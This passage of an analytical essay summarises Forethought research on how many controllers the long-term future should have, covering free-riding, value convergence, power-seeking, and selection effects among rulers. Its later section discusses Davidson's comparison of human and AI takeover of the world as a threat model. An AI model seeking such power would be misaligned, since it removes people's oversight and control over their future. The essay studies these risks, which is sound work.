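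### Why people would not pay voluntarily

Even when everyone agrees on the shared good, each person is tempted to let others pay for it. In the example with 10 billion people, someone who secretly keeps $9,900 while everyone else contributes has a utility of 755 instead of 505, because $9,900 makes almost no difference to a total of $99 trillion. If everyone keeps the money, each person's utility goes back to 260.

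*Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) measured a small version of this problem in an online experiment with 1,600 people. Each participant joined a group of 4 or 200, in which half the players were "rich", with $3.50, and half were "poor", with 10 cents. Before learning their roles, participants chose what they would do if they were rich. In one set of choices, they could pay 80, 100 or 120 cents to have 100 cents split among their group's poor players. In another, they voted on whether every rich player should pay that price so that every poor player would receive 100 cents.

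| Choice | Groups of 4 | Groups of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Give to all the poor players | 33.4% | 15.1% |
| Give to one poor player, chosen at random | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Give to one poor player, described as a partner | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Vote for a transfer from all rich to all poor | 50.9% | 48.9% |

Voluntary giving to the whole group fell by more than half in the large groups, while support for a compulsory transfer hardly changed. This fits the argument that people will vote for a tax to fund something they would not fund alone. Giving did not fall much when the experimenters described the recipient as a partner, which suggests that people give less when they think of themselves as part of a crowd.

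The voting results fit the linear model less well. A successful vote helped a hundred poor players in a group of 200 but only two in a group of four, at the same cost to the voter. If voters had valued each poor player's gain separately, they should have supported the transfer more in the large groups, but they didn't. They may have cared more about how their group divided its money than about how many people benefited. If people feel the same way about distant galaxies, adding controllers will not make them more willing to fund shared goods. However, the stakes were about a dollar, and people might choose differently when the stakes are galaxies.

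Better technology for making binding promises may not remove the need for taxes, because Forethought found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires signatures from 90% of people, each person has a reason to hold back and hope that others will sign, unless their own signature is likely to decide whether the threshold is reached.

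Suppose a thousand people each value spending on the shared good a hundredth as much as spending on themselves, and the contract takes $1 from each signatory if at least 900 sign. Success would be worth $9 to each of them. In the equilibrium that Forethought calculates, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time. The odds improve when the gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only a hundred-thousandth as much, it almost always fails, even though success would be worth $900 to each person.

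Future people might also be able to change what they want. Someone who expects an offer to help fund the shared good could stop caring about it beforehand. The organiser of the deal would then have no reason to include that person, and the others would fund the good that person used to want. If everyone who cares does the same, nobody is left to fund it. The organiser could promise to include anyone who had ever cared about the good, but the promise has to come before people change their values, so the two sides would race to commit first.

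Social pressure works in communities of hundreds or perhaps thousands, which may be too few. Forethought therefore favours taxation by a single government, or a small number of governments, whose citizens vote on which shared goods to fund. It warns against millions of independent territories with no way to make anyone contribute. But a majority can tax a minority for goods the minority doesn't want without funding the goods the minority does want.

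### When one ruler funds more than a crowd

The ruler in the table spends nothing on the shared good because personal projects never lose their appeal. Many people would eventually tire of making copies of themselves. Suppose instead that everyone's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is a person's spending on themselves and g is total spending on the shared good. In Forethought's equations, the ratio of shared to personal spending is then 0.01 for a single ruler, 0.01/N for N people who act separately, and 0.01 × N for N people who act together. For 10,000 people, that means:

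| Who decides | Resources spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| 10,000 people, separately | 0.0001% |
| One ruler | 1% |
| 10,000 people, together | 99% |

A ruler who owns everything soon runs out of attractive ways to spend it on themselves, and some of the rest goes to the shared good. If control is divided among ten thousand people, each has personal wants to satisfy first, so less goes to the shared good if they cannot coordinate. The argument for broad control therefore depends on a working tax system or something equally effective, at least for people who value extra personal spending less as they get richer.

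For some preferences, a ruler can spend even more on a shared good than a crowd that coordinates perfectly. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each person wants exactly one for personal use and values each unit spent on the shared good a hundredth as much. A ruler spends 99 units on the shared good, fifty people spend 50, and ninety-nine people spend only 1. With more than a hundred people, everyone gains more from the shared good than they lose if they all give up their personal shares, so they spend all 100 units on it. In this example, moderately broad control is the worst arrangement for funding the shared good. The effect depends on scarcity, since with a million units, even ninety-nine people would spend more than 99.9% on the shared good.

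People today behave as if neither coordination nor wealth mattered much. Someone who learns that a charity is far more effective than they had thought rarely gives it a much larger share of their income. If people always devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, say 5%, those goods get 5% whether control is concentrated or broad. If the fraction varies from person to person, the number of controllers affects only the spread of possible totals, as in the sampling model.

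A ruler might also fund the shared good because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. A sufficiently large universe could contain enormous numbers of agents who can never communicate with us but who make decisions in much the same way. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. Funding the shared good gives a ruler evidence that many similar agents are funding it too, whereas making copies of the ruler is evidence that those agents are copying themselves, which the ruler doesn't value. Forethought suggests that for each dollar the ruler spends, similar agents elsewhere could spend more than 10³⁰ dollars. If the argument is sound, free-riding stops being attractive and the number of controllers on Earth matters much less. But it depends on rulers accepting an unusual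 theory of rational choice, and on how closely their decisions correlate with those of distant strangers.

### Smaller coalitions and the wrong shared good

People who share several aims may coordinate on a less widely shared one. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist has a billion like-minded compatriots and values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as a good that all 10 billion people value. Humanity is only ten times as large as the group of compatriots, so coordinating with the compatriots is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as coordinating with everyone.

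Adding a single controller can be enough to break a universal deal. Suppose ten people from ten different countries each value copies of themselves at 1 per unit of resources, the glory of their own nation at 0.8, and a pleasure-filled world at 0.11 (figures adapted from Forethought's essay on moral diversity). If each puts one unit towards the pleasure-filled world, it is worth 1.1 to each of them, so they prefer it to making copies. If a compatriot of one of the ten joins, the two compatriots can get 1.6 from national glory but only 1.21 from the universal deal, so they leave it. The remaining nine would then get 0.99 from the deal, which is less than they get from copies, so it collapses. A compulsory tax could keep all eleven contributing, and nine of them would vote for it.

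The shared good may also be a poor use of resources. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. They might fill the galaxies with happy humans when other kinds of minds could have flourished more with the same resources. Forethought does not expect harmful agreements to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. It adds that if one use of resources is objectively best, many people may come to value it at least slightly, making it a natural candidate for a shared good.

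Control spread among many people can still be a gamble if they coordinate successfully, just as it can be if a majority vote binds everyone. If a population puts 99% of its resources into one good, the value of nearly everything it has depends on whether it chose well. Which good people share may matter more than how much they care about it, since even a weak preference can move almost all the money once enough people coordinate.

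### A few idealists among people who want little

The model of shared goods assumes that most people can always find a personal use for another galaxy. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026, no individual author named), which credits MacAskill with the basic idea, assumes the opposite in the model of idealists and rivals from the first section. Most people in that model are easygoers, who would be content with the Milky Way. The idealists, whom the essay calls bodhisattvas, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. The rivals want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, such as keeping space untouched.

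In an auction of the galaxies, easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours and leave the rest cheap, so idealists and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. If there are B idealists and R rivals, all equally wealthy, the value of the future is B/(B + R). If there are no idealists or rivals, the value is approximately zero.

Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen controller is an idealist, and q the probability that a controller is a rival. The chance that N controllers include nobody of either kind is (1 − p − q)^N. If the group does include some, each of them is an idealist with probability p/(p + q), so the idealists' expected share of the distant galaxies is also p/(p + q). Multiplying this by the chance that the group includes at least one idealist or rival gives

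expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

Suppose one person in 10,000 is an idealist and one in 10,000 is a rival. The same assumptions also determine the spread:

| Controllers | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Up to a few thousand controllers, each additional person raises the average outcome by almost the same amount, because each is another chance of including an idealist. Beyond about 100,000, adding people only brings the outcome closer to an even split between idealists and rivals.

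In this example, a single controller produces hardly any spread in outcomes, because the future is almost certain to be worth nearly nothing. This counts against the view that rule by one person is a high-variance bet. Adding controllers makes a great future possible before it makes one likely, so the standard deviation rises at first, peaking at about 0.42 with between 5,000 and 6,000 controllers. Reducing the number of controllers widens the spread only if the group is already large enough to include some idealists or rivals. Anyone who wants to gamble on concentrated control has to find a ruler with a better than even chance of being an idealist, which is 5,000 times the chance for a person drawn at random.

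If everyone is either an idealist or a rival, p + q = 1 and the expected value is p for any number of controllers, as in the sampling model. The advantage of a large group therefore comes from the easygoers, who do nothing with distant galaxies when they alone are in charge but readily give them up when others want them.

The essay's author estimates p by multiplying three rough guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good. Of those, between 10% and 50% might reflect on their values in the right way, and of those who do, between 1% and 100% might have started from the right intuitions. This puts p between one in a million and one in four. Rivals are probably about as common, since they too must care about distant galaxies and times. If their rate is within a factor of a thousand of p, the author expects each tenfold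 increase in the number of controllers to help by a similar amount, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million controllers.

Adding controllers stops helping much sooner if rivals are common. Suppose one person in 10,000 is still an idealist, but one in 100 is a rival. The expected value then levels off just below 0.01, after only a few hundred controllers. If half of people are rivals, it can never exceed 0.0002. But rivals with personal projects may still place a small value on the idealists' aims. If they value those aims a thousandth as much as their own, a thousand or more controllers who can coordinate might spend nearly everything on the idealists' aims. Whether rivals value these aims at all could therefore matter far more than the number of idealists.

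### One person who can ruin everything

So far, the worst an extra controller could do was compete for galaxies. Forethought then adds the destroyers from the first section, any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might trigger false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Another, wanting to expand as quickly as possible, might start a race into space that wastes most of the resources there. A ruthless person who wanted neither outcome could still threaten either one to extort concessions.

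If d is the rate of destroyers, the future has value only when the group includes no destroyer and at least one idealist. The expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N].

The first term in the brackets is the chance of including no destroyer. The second subtracts the cases in which the group also includes no idealist or rival, leaving only easygoers. With idealists and rivals at one in 10,000 each, the best number of controllers is:

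| Rate of destroyers | Best number of controllers | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Making destroyers 10,000 times rarer raises the best number of controllers only ninefold, because that number depends mainly on how many people it takes to be reasonably sure of including an idealist. The rate of destroyers matters much more for what happens when there are more controllers than that. If a destroyer leaves a future worth −1 instead of 0, the best number for the middle row falls slightly, to about 21,000.

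At any of these rates, a group of eight billion would almost certainly include a destroyer, and the expected value would be practically zero. If every controller could destroy the universe, this would be a decisive argument against giving everyone control, but the essay considers it unlikely that every controller would have that power. The most plausible danger is that a destroyer acts secretly after people have spread across space. The others could guard against this by demanding verifiable commitments before anyone leaves the solar system.

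People can have a say in how society uses its resources without having access to dangerous technology. Eight billion people could vote on taxes for shared goods while a much smaller, closely supervised group controlled the spacecraft. The number of people who share control over resources could then be far larger than the number able to cause destruction.

### Ten thousand to a million

The essay's author concludes that these considerations together favour between 10,000 and a million controllers. The upper end comes from the models without destroyers, in which the chances of including an idealist and of funding a shared good both keep improving up to about a million controllers. The lower end matches the model with destroyers, in which extra controllers help up to about 10,000 and do harm after that. That model uses destroyer rates from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, with each tenfold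 step equally likely. The author also expects a varied group to reflect better on its values, with most of the benefit coming from the first 10,000 people or fewer.

The range is based on the assumption that any two controllers differ as much as two randomly chosen living people. Real ruling groups would usually be more alike, so 10,000 people in power could provide much less variety than 10,000 people chosen at random. The range also depends on the correct moral view being linear. If value has diminishing returns instead, the case for including more people is probably stronger. The range is also very sensitive to guesses about how rare each kind of person is, and these guesses vary by factors of thousands.

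The author's best guess for the ideal number of controllers is higher than the range. The models leave out the unfairness of giving a few people control over everyone's future, and the fact that those people would probably gain it illegitimately, such as through a coup. The models also draw controllers at random, which ignores any tendency for power-seekers to have worse values.

Even so, some forms of concentration look much worse than others in these models. If ratios between one and a million are as likely as Forethought supposes, a coup that leaves ten people in charge loses five sixths of the chance of funding a shared good. An economy in which a million capital owners hold all the wealth loses none of it, as long as the owners can coordinate and are as varied as the rest of humanity. The author therefore thinks preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is especially important, more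 so than preventing slower and more diffuse trends such as rising wealth inequality.

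## Whether controllers' values would converge on reflection

Trade and shared funding matter because people want different things. But whoever controls the long-term future will have a very long time to think about what they want. If nearly everyone who reflected carefully ended up with the same good values, giving control to one person would be hardly riskier than sharing it among a billion voters.

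In the sampling model, let p now be the chance that a randomly chosen person ends up with good values after reflection. If p is 0.99, a lone ruler is a fairly safe choice. If p is 0.5 and people reach their conclusions independently, a lone ruler has an even chance of ending up with good values, while a billion people who divided the resources would almost certainly put about half of the resources to good use. Concentrated and broad control differ most in this case. But if p is 0.5 because everyone will reach the same conclusion and nobody knows whether it will be right, dividing the resources among a billion people is as risky as giving them all to one ruler. So if everyone would agree after reflection, the number of controllers doesn't matter, but the future is safe only if the values they agree on are good.

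Forethought calls the hopeful case "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power come to the right moral view and care enough to act on it. They have to want whatever is best, not just a particular thing they believe is best. Someone who helps the poor, and wouldn't change course after learning that another cause mattered more, doesn't have this motivation.

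A ruler could fail to reflect, reach the wrong answer, or ignore the right one. If a ruler had a 70% chance of avoiding each failure, given that they had avoided the earlier ones, they would have a 34% chance of avoiding all three.

### What present agreement is worth

People with very different moral views agree that health is good, but health is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both recommend it. With much better technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in that.

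People also conform under pressure. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, and the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights are weaker evidence that people converge on the truth than they seem, because people today judge the past by today's values and would see progress whichever values had won. Forethought illustrates this with the writer Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends spread out along a beach at sunset, who each see the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. It also cites research, which it has not vetted, suggesting that over the last 40 years Western countries have moved away from the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

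Even real agreement may not come from moral reasoning. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a historical trend towards agreement can help defend this view only if people came to agree for rational reasons. Conquest, trade and industrial work could all make values more alike without anyone learning anything about ethics.

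Past moral progress also depended heavily on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't protest, and a company could design digital minds that never complain. A ruler who dealt fairly with every group that protested could still get these cases wrong.

### Reflection as a random walk

Forethought's picture of two walkers who gradually lose sight of each other can be modelled as a random walk. Each person's moral view is a point on a plane, and everyone starts at the same point and takes independent random steps. The expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them, on average, ten times as far apart.

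This model assumes that reflection has no preferred direction, which is the point in dispute. If each person takes one random step of length 1 a year, two people will typically be about 141 steps apart after 10,000 years. If each person also moves 1% of the remaining way towards the best view every year, the typical distance between them levels off at about 10 steps. So a weak pull can keep people in the same region, although 10 steps may still be too far if only a narrow range of views would lead to the best futures. A pull towards a mistaken view, perhaps because everyone relies on the same AI adviser, would keep people just as close together.

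Nobody knows whether controllers' values would converge on reflection. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what might happen when people reformulate their values as they come to understand the world better. Small details of that process could drive very similar values far apart, or values that started far apart could turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing.

### With and without moral truth

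If there are moral truths, they could lead controllers' values to converge. Forethought agrees that moral truths would make convergence in belief more likely, but it expects the correct view to seem strange to most people and doubts that they would act on it. Some philosophers hold that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what morality demands, as when someone avoids a lecture about giving to charity. Otherwise, people can accept that they ought to give and still not do it.

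If there are no such truths, accurate convergence has to mean that people would come to share the same values after each reflecting in the way they think best. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about most of what to do with a galaxy. They would need to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. They might also reflect in different ways, for example if one gives more weight than the other to simple theories over first intuitions.

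Small chances of disagreement add up. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them. If the chance is 50% for each question, it is about one in a million for all 20. How much this matters depends on how sharply value drops as futures become less like the best ones. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit could tolerate many of these disagreements.

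The argument about anti-realism seems stronger than the argument about realism. A ruler who owns several galaxies may need very little motivation to do good with most of them, because selfish wants can usually be satisfied with less. Forethought replies that some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied, and that the very rich are not especially generous today. It estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. But in a footnote to the essay, it estimates that giving is perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend, since they reinvest most of their income, and this suggests a much more generous ruler than the 6% figure does.

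### Replies on behalf of convergence

Better advice from AI systems might remove many disagreements. Two people who disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences should agree once an AI system can predict those consequences well. Each person could also have AI systems simulate millions of years of their own reflection, from many starting points.

People may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach by reflecting, though. You might suspect that after thinking about ethics for countless years you would stop favouring your partner over strangers, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present this year. Forethought points out that politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and to ask them how to carry out a policy rather than whether their values are wrong.

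Another reply is that moral reflection already seems to move people in a particular direction. People often change their minds for reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and many would give extra weight to the views of someone who had thought about a question for much longer. This is some evidence that reflection makes values converge, at least among people with similar backgrounds. It is weaker evidence about what a thousand years of reflection would do, because shared culture could also explain the pattern.

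The argument that most helps the case for a lone ruler is that people can want one another to get what they want without sharing one another's values. Some readers of Forethought's essay expected to keep this wish after reflection. A ruler who kept it could serve billions of people while disagreeing with nearly all of them, and would have to be right about one thing rather than many. Forethought doubts that the wish would last, because after enough reflection both the person who holds it and the person it concerns might be almost unrecognisable. It compares such hopes to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever. The wish also doesn't settle what to do about people who don't exist yet, and a ruler of the long-term future would decide who comes to exist.

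The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, calls convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Carlsmith starts from the familiar worry that an AI whose goals differ slightly from ours might create a worthless future if it pursued them with enough power. The same could be true of people. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, agree on many everyday cases, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life.

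Carlsmith thinks many people would rule far better than an AI with alien goals, and he does not conclude that nearly everyone would be a disastrous ruler. He suggests that the danger comes partly from letting anyone have that much power. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because no one can impose their values on everyone else.

### Would secure power make a ruler better?

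Some people also think security would improve a ruler's values. Most dictators have had good reason to fear a violent death, and fear makes people cruel. Others have been cruel for profit, as Leopold II of Belgium was when he brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Others have relied on subordinates who lied to them. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in the following years.

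Some people expect most rulers with a loyal and honest superintelligent adviser to start out fairly generous and then improve over centuries of safety, criticism and good advice. They argue that most people wish others more good than harm, and that such a ruler would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour, could easily be well informed and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. They still fear the occasional sadist, and some accept that risk mainly because they think giving everyone AI that could design new weapons would be worse.

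Critics reply that comfort makes people complacent. People often re-examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler who could fix any discomfort by asking might never re-examine theirs. If an all-powerful AI granted a three-year-old's every wish and presented challenges only on request, the child would be unlikely to grow into a wise adult. An adult ruler with the same powers might not mature much either.

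Rulers also choose who advises them. An honest adviser can correct a ruler who wants correction, but rulers have often preferred people who agree with them, and they could order an AI system to agree with them too. Different advisers might lead the same ruler to utilitarianism, Confucianism or a new religion, and each could truthfully promise a more fulfilling life.

Even with plenty of time, which the optimistic view relies on, a ruler may never examine their values seriously. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of beginning to do so and a 2% chance of doing something that rules it out, such as altering their own mind. One or the other will almost certainly happen eventually. Serious reflection comes first only a third of the time, and a longer reign does not improve those odds.

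There is little direct historical evidence for either side, because no ruler has ever been completely secure. Leopold treated Belgians far better than Congolese, which critics attribute to his greater power over the Congolese and optimists attribute to greed. The displacement of Native Americans is harder for the optimists to explain, because the United States drove them out even though it did not depend on their labour, but greed could still be a motive because it wanted their land. Psychologists have studied people with modest and temporary power, and their findings may not apply to someone who can never lose it.

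Perhaps a closer comparison is how people treat beings already at their mercy. Most people are kind to their pets and children, but they also pay for tens of billions of animals to live in misery on farms, usually without any ill will. A very rich ruler could end that kind of suffering cheaply, but would have to notice it and care. Physical safety also doesn't end every kind of competition. Many people who are safe and well fed still worry about what others think of them, and a ruler might pursue admiration by helping people or by controlling what they believe.

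If the optimists are right about ordinary decency, secure power would remove much of the risk of cruelty, but it would not make a great future likely. A kind ruler could give every living person a long and happy life and still leave most of the galaxies empty, or fill them with the wrong kind of minds. On the linear views from earlier sections, that future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best one.

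Another problem, raised by a reader who replied to Carlsmith, is that people may not be able to reflect well alone. The reader did not know how to make moral progress except among many peers with roughly equal power, and an absolute ruler has no such peers. If the reader is right, concentrating control both picks one person's conclusions out of many and makes that person less likely to reach good ones than they would have been as an ordinary member of a large society.

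### Seeking control for the sake of good values

Someone who doubts that others will converge on good values, but trusts their own, may feel obliged to gain as much power as possible. Forethought answers by distinguishing three scenarios:

1. Hardly any beings with different preferences converge, even in good conditions.
2. Humans generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems.
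3. A fairly large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge.

Many people believe that humans would converge on the same values on reflection but other minds would not. Forethought considers this less plausible than the other possibilities. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, and anything strong enough to do that, such as unusually good arguments for the correct view, would probably influence other minds too.

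The case for seeking power is strongest in the first scenario. Even there, the person in Forethought's example from the first section adds only about a millionth of the possible value by multiplying a tiny share of power a hundredfold.

In the third scenario, Forethought supposes that civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, so the future has an expected value of 0.08. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds a millionth, as much as a hundredfold increase in power added in the first scenario. Forethought thinks someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that.

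The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose that only the first and third are possible, that seeking power helps only in the first, and that ordinary work helps only in the third. Suppose too that a lifetime of ordinary work raises the chance of survival by one in 10,000, which is generous. This adds 0.00001 to the expected value of the future. Seeking power is then the better choice if the first scenario is more likely than the figure in the second column:

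| Share of control the person can expect to gain | Required probability of no convergence |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 91% |
| One in 100,000 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 1% |
| One in 100 | 0.1% |

The last row describes someone with a 1% chance of taking over completely, perhaps a head of state or the head of a leading AI company. Forethought's numbers do not discourage such a person at all, and Forethought concedes in a footnote that the argument "only goes through if you are not already extremely powerful".

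Including the harm that an attempt to seize control could do changes the result. If the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the future, perhaps through a war, the expected loss is 0.008 in the third scenario, and the required probability in the last row rises from 0.1% to about 44%. For the powerful, the damage they might do matters much more than the ordinary work they would give up. But someone who is certain that nobody else will converge sees almost nothing worth protecting in a future that others control, so this calculation won't deter them, however dangerous the attempt is.

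MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second reason to focus on the third scenario, though they call this reason much more debatable. If values don't converge, MacAskill expects to care less about what happens on a cosmic scale, so there would be less to gain from controlling it. People whose ambitions don't depend on convergence have no reason to accept this argument.

### Whether to trust one's future self

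A person who gains power has to rely on their future self. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* and its notes, MacAskill lists several ways this could go wrong. The future self may give in to temptation, lose good judgement among flatterers, or have different goals. The person may also have misunderstood their motives from the start, because evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power well and then used it for themselves.

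This problem is worst in the first scenario. If reflection leads similar people in different directions, it could also lead a ruler far from the values that made taking power seem justified. Carlsmith takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion, in which a person trusts only their present self to rule, because even a book or an attack of indigestion could change their values just enough to ruin the future. Someone who thinks their own reflection is the standard of what is good can avoid this absurdity by endorsing whatever values it leads to. But then they are seizing power for values they can't specify in advance, rather than for the ones they hold now.

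### When every faction reasons the same way

Suppose ten factions hold incompatible views and each is 90% sure it is right. At least nine of them are wrong. If they all follow the rule that anyone confident in their values should take control, the quickest or most ruthless faction gets power. The rule doesn't favor a faction that is right, because all ten are equally confident.

The factions could also all lose by their own standards. Suppose two factions can each either share control or try to seize it. If both share, trade gives each a future worth 0.6 by its own values. If only one tries to seize control, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0. If both try, each has an even chance of winning, but the conflict lowers the value of the winner's future to 0.8, so each faction's expected value is 0.4. Trying to seize control is better for each faction whatever the other does, so both try, and each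 does worse in expectation than if both had shared.

MacAskill recommends acting as people would from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which faction they will belong to. They would want to increase the total available to everyone instead of any one faction's share. Acting this way also has practical advantages, because people are more willing to help with projects they also want to succeed. They distrust anyone who gathers power for good ends, since someone with bad ends would do the same. None of this constrains a faction that can win without help, so the others have reason to prevent any faction from reaching that position.

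*How to Make the Future Better* describes these as considerations rather than conclusive arguments. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners spent decades building influence, and well-meaning people can also trust bad actors too much. MacAskill favours giving power to others rather than taking it oneself, and gaining influence in ways that work better for people who are right. Public argument is one such way because opponents can answer back, whereas a coup works equally well whether or not its leaders have good values.

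## Whether the good tail is as large as the bad one

In most of the models so far, the controller is drawn at random from humanity. In practice, whoever controls the future will probably have wanted power and beaten others who wanted it too. The dinner example in the first section allowed for this with a pushy neighbour, who lowered the expected score a little. But this kind of selection can change the tails much more than it changes the average.

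Suppose the quality of people's values follows a bell curve, and people who win power have the same spread of values as everyone else but an average half a standard deviation lower. Values at least three standard deviations below humanity's average are then nearly five times as common among the powerful as among people in general, while values equally far above it are about a sixth as common. The two tails are the same size for humanity as a whole, but among the powerful the bad tail is about 27 times as large as the good one. So even if powerful people are only slightly worse than others on average, betting on one of them could carry a much larger chance of extremely bad values than of extremely good ones.

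### Takeover as evidence about values

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted by Forethought in January 2025, compares a human taking over the world with an AI system doing so. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can try to reward only good behaviour. But most people, and perhaps most AI systems, would never try to take over the world. The comparison should be between the humans and the AI systems that would, and both are probably worse than average.

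This matters more when values vary more widely. Suppose only those who score below −1 on some scale of values would seize power. If people score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, those who seize power average about −1.5. Suppose AI systems score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 because we know less about what they will want. They are better than people on average, but the ones that seize power average about −2.2.

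The same arithmetic applies to humans alone. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, those who seized power would average about −2.3. Under this kind of selection, more variety in human values makes the expected ruler worse, even though that variety is supposed to give a single ruler a chance of greatness.

These figures are based on the assumption that only people with bad values seize power. Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their respect for the law, for property and for other people's freedom. A person with excellent goals but no such scruples might also want to take over. So a takeover is strong evidence that the new ruler lacks these scruples, but weaker evidence about what the ruler will do with the galaxies.

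Davidson thinks the sort of person who would seize power for a small group is probably self-obsessed and manipulative, and more likely than an AI system to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, but warns that AI systems trained mostly on automated tasks might waste much of the future.

On the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, which hardly any competent person wants. But even if the reader is right about AI, people who seize power are not a random sample of humanity.

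### Who tries to take power, and who succeeds

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. All of them have already won at least one contest for power.

Psychologists often study malevolence through the dark tetrad of traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends). *Reducing long term risks from malevolent actors* attributes malevolent traits to Hitler, Mao and Stalin, and cites their enormous personality cults as evidence of narcissism. Such people can be hard to recognise in advance. *What is malevolence?* points out that dark traits come in degrees and that people who have them can also have moral convictions.

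According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most fanatics who gained power, including Lenin and Mao, did so through coups or revolutions. Their certainty that they were right, their willingness to use terror and sometimes their readiness to die for the cause gave them an advantage over more scrupulous rivals. By contrast, very kind people rarely want to stage a coup and would probably be bad at it.

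The article also describes fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Those ten account for 68% of the deaths in all 116 atrocities that killed more than 100,000 people, so the harm has a fat tail. But we can't tell from a list of atrocities how often ruthless people win power, because it leaves out every ruler who didn't commit one.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how selection could affect the bet:

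| Values | Share of humanity | Relative chance of taking power | Share of those who take power | Value of the future they create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.2 | 2% | 1 |
| Ordinary | 89% | 1 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Cruel | 1% | 20 | 18% | −1 |

A ruler drawn at random from humanity would have an expected value of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.23. For a ruler who took power, the expected value would be 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.55. The second gamble is much riskier, and almost all of the added risk is on the bad side.

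The relative chances in the table may be too pessimistic about future takeovers. In the past, winning absolute power usually took political manoeuvring and a strong will to dominate others. With advanced AI, it might depend more on understanding early what the technology can do and how much is at stake. A coup with little bloodshed would also attract a wider range of people. If good people in the example were as likely as ordinary people to take power, and cruel people only three times as likely, the expected value would rise to 0.42, almost as high as for a random draw.

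This reply weakens the case for a large selection effect, but it gives little reason to expect better-than-average rulers. Technical foresight is not a moral virtue, and a person who has it must still decide to take power away from everyone else. An appreciation of the stakes could also attract fanatics, who often think on a grand scale, as Hitler did when he sought an empire that would last a thousand years. Even if fanatics and malevolent people are only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, as the article on fanaticism allows, they could do so much more harm with absolute power that a small difference in likelihood matters a great deal.

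### Why the worst futures may be further from zero

The bet could be lopsided even if kind and cruel rulers were equally likely to gain control, because the worst futures may be much worse than the best ones are good.

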